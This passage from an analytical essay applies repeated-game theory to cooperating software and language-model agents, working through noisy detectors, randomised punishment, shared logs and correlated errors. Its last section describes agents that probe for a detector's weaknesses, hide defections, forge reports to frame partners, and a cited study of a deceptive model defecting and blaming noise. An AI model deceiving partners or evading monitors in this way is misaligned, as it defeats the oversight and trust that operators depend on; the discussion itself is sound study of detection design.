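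The argument assumes errors in detection, so it would not apply to evidence that only a defection could produce. Two contradictory statements signed with the same cryptographic key might be such evidence. Judging from the case where α = 0, agents that punished only on such proof would never punish a complier, and they would still deter cheating if most breaches left proof. But many breaches, such as careless work or withheld effort, will not leave proof.

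Engineers met this problem in wireless networks whose radios relay one another's packets. When a collision between transmissions keeps a radio from hearing its neighbour forward a packet, it may misclassify a cooperative neighbour as selfish and punish it. To address this, Juan José Jaramillo and R. Srikant proposed DARWIN in 2007, a reputation scheme that limits retaliation after such a mistake so that cooperation resumes quickly.

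The argument also requires that agents carry out their threats, because excusing every doubtful alarm would excuse cheats too. Agents can safely excuse some alarms at random, or accept an excuse that a cheat could not offer, such as an independent record of a network failure.

Whether the agents would comply without a threat also matters. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a game where helping a stranger leaves the helper worse off and nobody can reward the helper later. GPT-4o Mini still helped 36 per cent of the time, while two other chat models never did. Models trained to reason step by step followed the incentives more closely, cooperating when a good reputation would benefit them later and refusing when it would not, whereas chat models often cooperated even when doing so did not benefit them. If that pattern continues, threats will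 matter more as agents get better at reasoning.

When the agents comply and carry out their threats, every punishment falls on an agent that complied. Punishment happens with probability α × ρ in each cooperative period, so a designer can predict how often it will happen, but not when. With the same detector, the designer can make punishments rarer by making them harsher. But if the agents judge each period separately and punish each other jointly, each still loses at least α/(β − α) per period on average.

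### A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose two agents play the partnership game and both see the output of a detector with α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. The average loss is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056 per period, so each agent earns about 1.944 instead of 2. At δ = 0.95, the smallest punishment probability that deters defection is

ρ = 0.05/[0.95 × (1.90 − 0.15)] ≈ 0.030.

If punishment is permanent, the agents therefore need to punish only about 3% of alarms. Two compliant agents would then trigger punishment after about 665 periods on average, compared with about 35 if one agent always shirked. With 1,000 pairs of compliant agents, an operator should expect about 50 alarms and one or two permanent breakdowns per period.

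The next table compares this lottery with other responses to an alarm at δ = 0.95. The frequencies show how often periods are cooperative when the agents always comply.

| Response | How often compliers suffer it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection after every alarm | Once in 20 periods | 1.03 |
| One period of defection after every alarm | Once in 20 periods | 1.91 |
| One period of defection after 60% of alarms | Once in 33 periods | 1.94 |
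| Permanent defection after 3% of alarms | Once in 665 periods | 1.94 |
| Reports every two periods; after two bad signals, permanent defection with probability 0.62 | Once in about 1,280 periods | 1.97 |
| A separate detector for each agent, and a fine of 1.11 paid to the other | Once in 20 periods for each agent | 2.00 |

An agent that never forgives loses almost half the value of cooperation, even with a detector this good. The lottery gives the same payoff whether the punishment is brief or permanent, but the two versions would suit different operators. Permanent punishment fails badly if the agents cannot easily find new partners, while brief punishment leads to regular complaints from agents that did nothing wrong. Fines remove the average loss, but the detector still makes mistakes.

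If detection is 95 per cent accurate, an agent cooperates and its partner defects in 1 per cent of periods, only about 16 per cent of alarms follow an actual defection. The agents should still follow the punishment rule, because its purpose is to deter future defections, not to establish guilt. But an operator who describes each punished agent as a proven cheat will usually be wrong.

### Shared logs and copied detectors

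These models were developed for firms and human partners, so applying their results to software is an inference unless a named study makes the connection. Software agents have an advantage because they can write their observations to a shared log. This makes private signals public, so both agents know when a punishment begins and ends. It also avoids the problem that an agent who expects its partner to comply has no reason to act on a bad signal that only it has seen.

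Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for their helping game, in which no two agents meet more than once. If only the two agents involved see what happened, nobody helps in equilibrium. If the agent that needed help publicly reports whether it received any, helping can be an equilibrium when δ is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit, the same threshold as when everyone sees everything. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to help.

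The example assumes truthful reports, so it has no false alarms. If reports were sometimes wrong and agents permanently stopped helping anyone with a bad report, they would eventually help no one, as under grim trigger. In experiments with eight language models, public reports consistently increased helping. Agents could also compare reports with their own experience, which helped them disregard false ones.

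Logging cannot correct an entry that was wrong when an agent wrote it, just as voting could not correct the false records in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment. Logging also interferes with deliberate delay, so agents that could gain from seeing their signals only in batches would have to keep the entries sealed until each batch ends.

If both agents run the same detector on the same data, they will raise the same false alarms, which makes their signals almost public. Mailath and Morris's results suggest that this helps them coordinate, provided that their rule depends only on recent signals. But neither agent can use the other's signal to check its own, because both detectors make the same errors.

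Suppose the agents punish only when two detectors both raise an alarm, each with α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. If the errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.0025 and the detection rate is about 0.90, so the loss per period falls from 0.056 to 0.003. If the second detector is an exact copy of the first, the loss stays at 0.056. If it repeats the first one's output only a fifth of the time and is otherwise independent, the loss is 0.013, nearly five times the loss under full independence.

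Shared errors also make failures happen at the same time. Across 1,000 pairs with independent detectors, about 50 pairs have a false alarm in each period. If the same event causes an error in every detector, there may be no false alarms for 19 periods and 1,000 in the next. The average is the same, but an operator could find every pair punishing at once.

### Fast reactions and lotteries

Software can react much faster than a cartel. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem implies that faster reactions can make cooperation harder to sustain when evidence accumulates gradually and does not show who defected, but not when the evidence consists of distinct events that are much more common after a defection. Current language-model agents are often slow, though. Keppo and colleagues needed two to three days to run a game of 1,000 pricing periods, or about three to four minutes per period. Bichler and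 colleagues had some agents update their prices only every 25 periods to save money. Designers can therefore choose how often agents act, and the theory supports a fixed schedule that the agents cannot secretly speed up.

A lottery that both agents can check lets them punish after the same 3 per cent of alarms, so that neither punishes alone. Two programs could run a jointly controlled lottery by each publishing an encrypted commitment to a number before either reveals its number. An agent might refuse to reveal its number after seeing that the result would lead to punishment, so the rule would have to treat a refusal as a draw for punishment. If an agent's random numbers are biased, Solan and colleagues' procedures for biased coins could still produce the right odds.

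Two agents can still agree to ignore the result, and messages make such agreements easier. Software may have an advantage here, because a designer can write the punishment into code that the agents cannot change, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did with their trigger. Baliga and colleagues found that a defender who can commit in advance deters every attacker at least as well as one who cannot. This suggests that agents would gain from a fixed rule that their partners can inspect, though a fixed rule is also easier to study for weaknesses.

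### Error rates that drift

The calculations so far assume that the agents know α and β. In practice, a detector may perform worse on new tasks or after an update, and the smallest effective ρ leaves no margin for this. Suppose ρ is 0.030, as in the example, and the detection rate falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A defector then gains 1 and loses only about 0.83 on average, so defecting is worthwhile. If the false-alarm rate instead doubles to 0.10, the average loss is about 0.92, which is still less than the gain.

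When the punishment follows a public signal, a small margin reduces payoffs only slightly. Raising ρ to 0.04 restores deterrence in either case, though it is not quite enough if both rates worsen together. It lowers each agent's payoff by less than 0.02 per period while the detector works as intended. The private strategies of Ely and Välimäki allow no such margin, because they work only if each agent is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

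Agents could try to estimate the error rates from their records. When everyone complies, they can estimate α from the share of bad signals, but they can't estimate β because the records contain no defections. The only way to measure β is then to stage some defections, much as the observed partners in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's scheme secretly departed from their normal actions. Agents also can't tell from a rise in alarms alone whether the detector has deteriorated or agents have begun to cheat.

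Statistical tests face the same difficulty. Capitaine and colleagues give the example of financial auditing, in which auditors predict a firm's figures from past trends or a regression and investigate results that differ too much. The limit on false punishment in the paper's continuous test depends on knowing how honest players behave. If honest behaviour changes for an innocent reason, the limit no longer holds, and the test may eventually punish every honest player.

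### Agents that learn to hide or forge

Once agents look for a detector's weaknesses, its average performance matters less, and deterrence depends on its detection rate for the kind of defection it is worst at catching.

| Detection rate for the best-hidden defection | Smallest ρ at δ = 0.95 | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | None is enough | – |

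These figures assume that α stays at 0.05 and that a hidden defection yields as much as any other. In the last row, even permanent punishment after every alarm would not deter an agent with δ = 0.95. If every copy of a detector has the same weakness, an agent that finds it once can use it against all of them.

An agent could also defect on purpose and blame it on noise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell the difference. They compared two kinds of round in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate: those in which it meant to defect, and those in which it meant to cooperate but the software reversed its move. A classifier given the agent's message did moderately better than chance at telling them apart, and one given its private reasoning did no better than chance. A classifier given the model's internal activity distinguished them perfectly.

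Such a method could give agents the kind of evidence that helped people cooperate when Rand and colleagues showed them their partner's intentions. But the test included only 25 reversed moves, all from one small model. The researchers also took their reading just as the model was stating its choice, so the classifier may have detected only the word the model was about to produce. Agents run by competing firms are also unlikely to give one another the access this method requires.

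Forgery instead raises α for an innocent agent. Its effects can spread through a group even if nobody punishes. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) models groups of language-model agents that earn the most if enough of them publicly choose a risky joint option. The agents choose in turn, after seeing public reports that may be corrupt. A false report of a safe choice makes cooperation look rarer, which can make the safe option a better choice for the next agent. If that agent chooses it and truthfully reports doing so, later agents see two discouraging reports instead of one.

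Fines make forgery and other kinds of framing more tempting because the accuser collects the money. Fines would keep their benefit if neither agent could control the detector or tamper with its input data.
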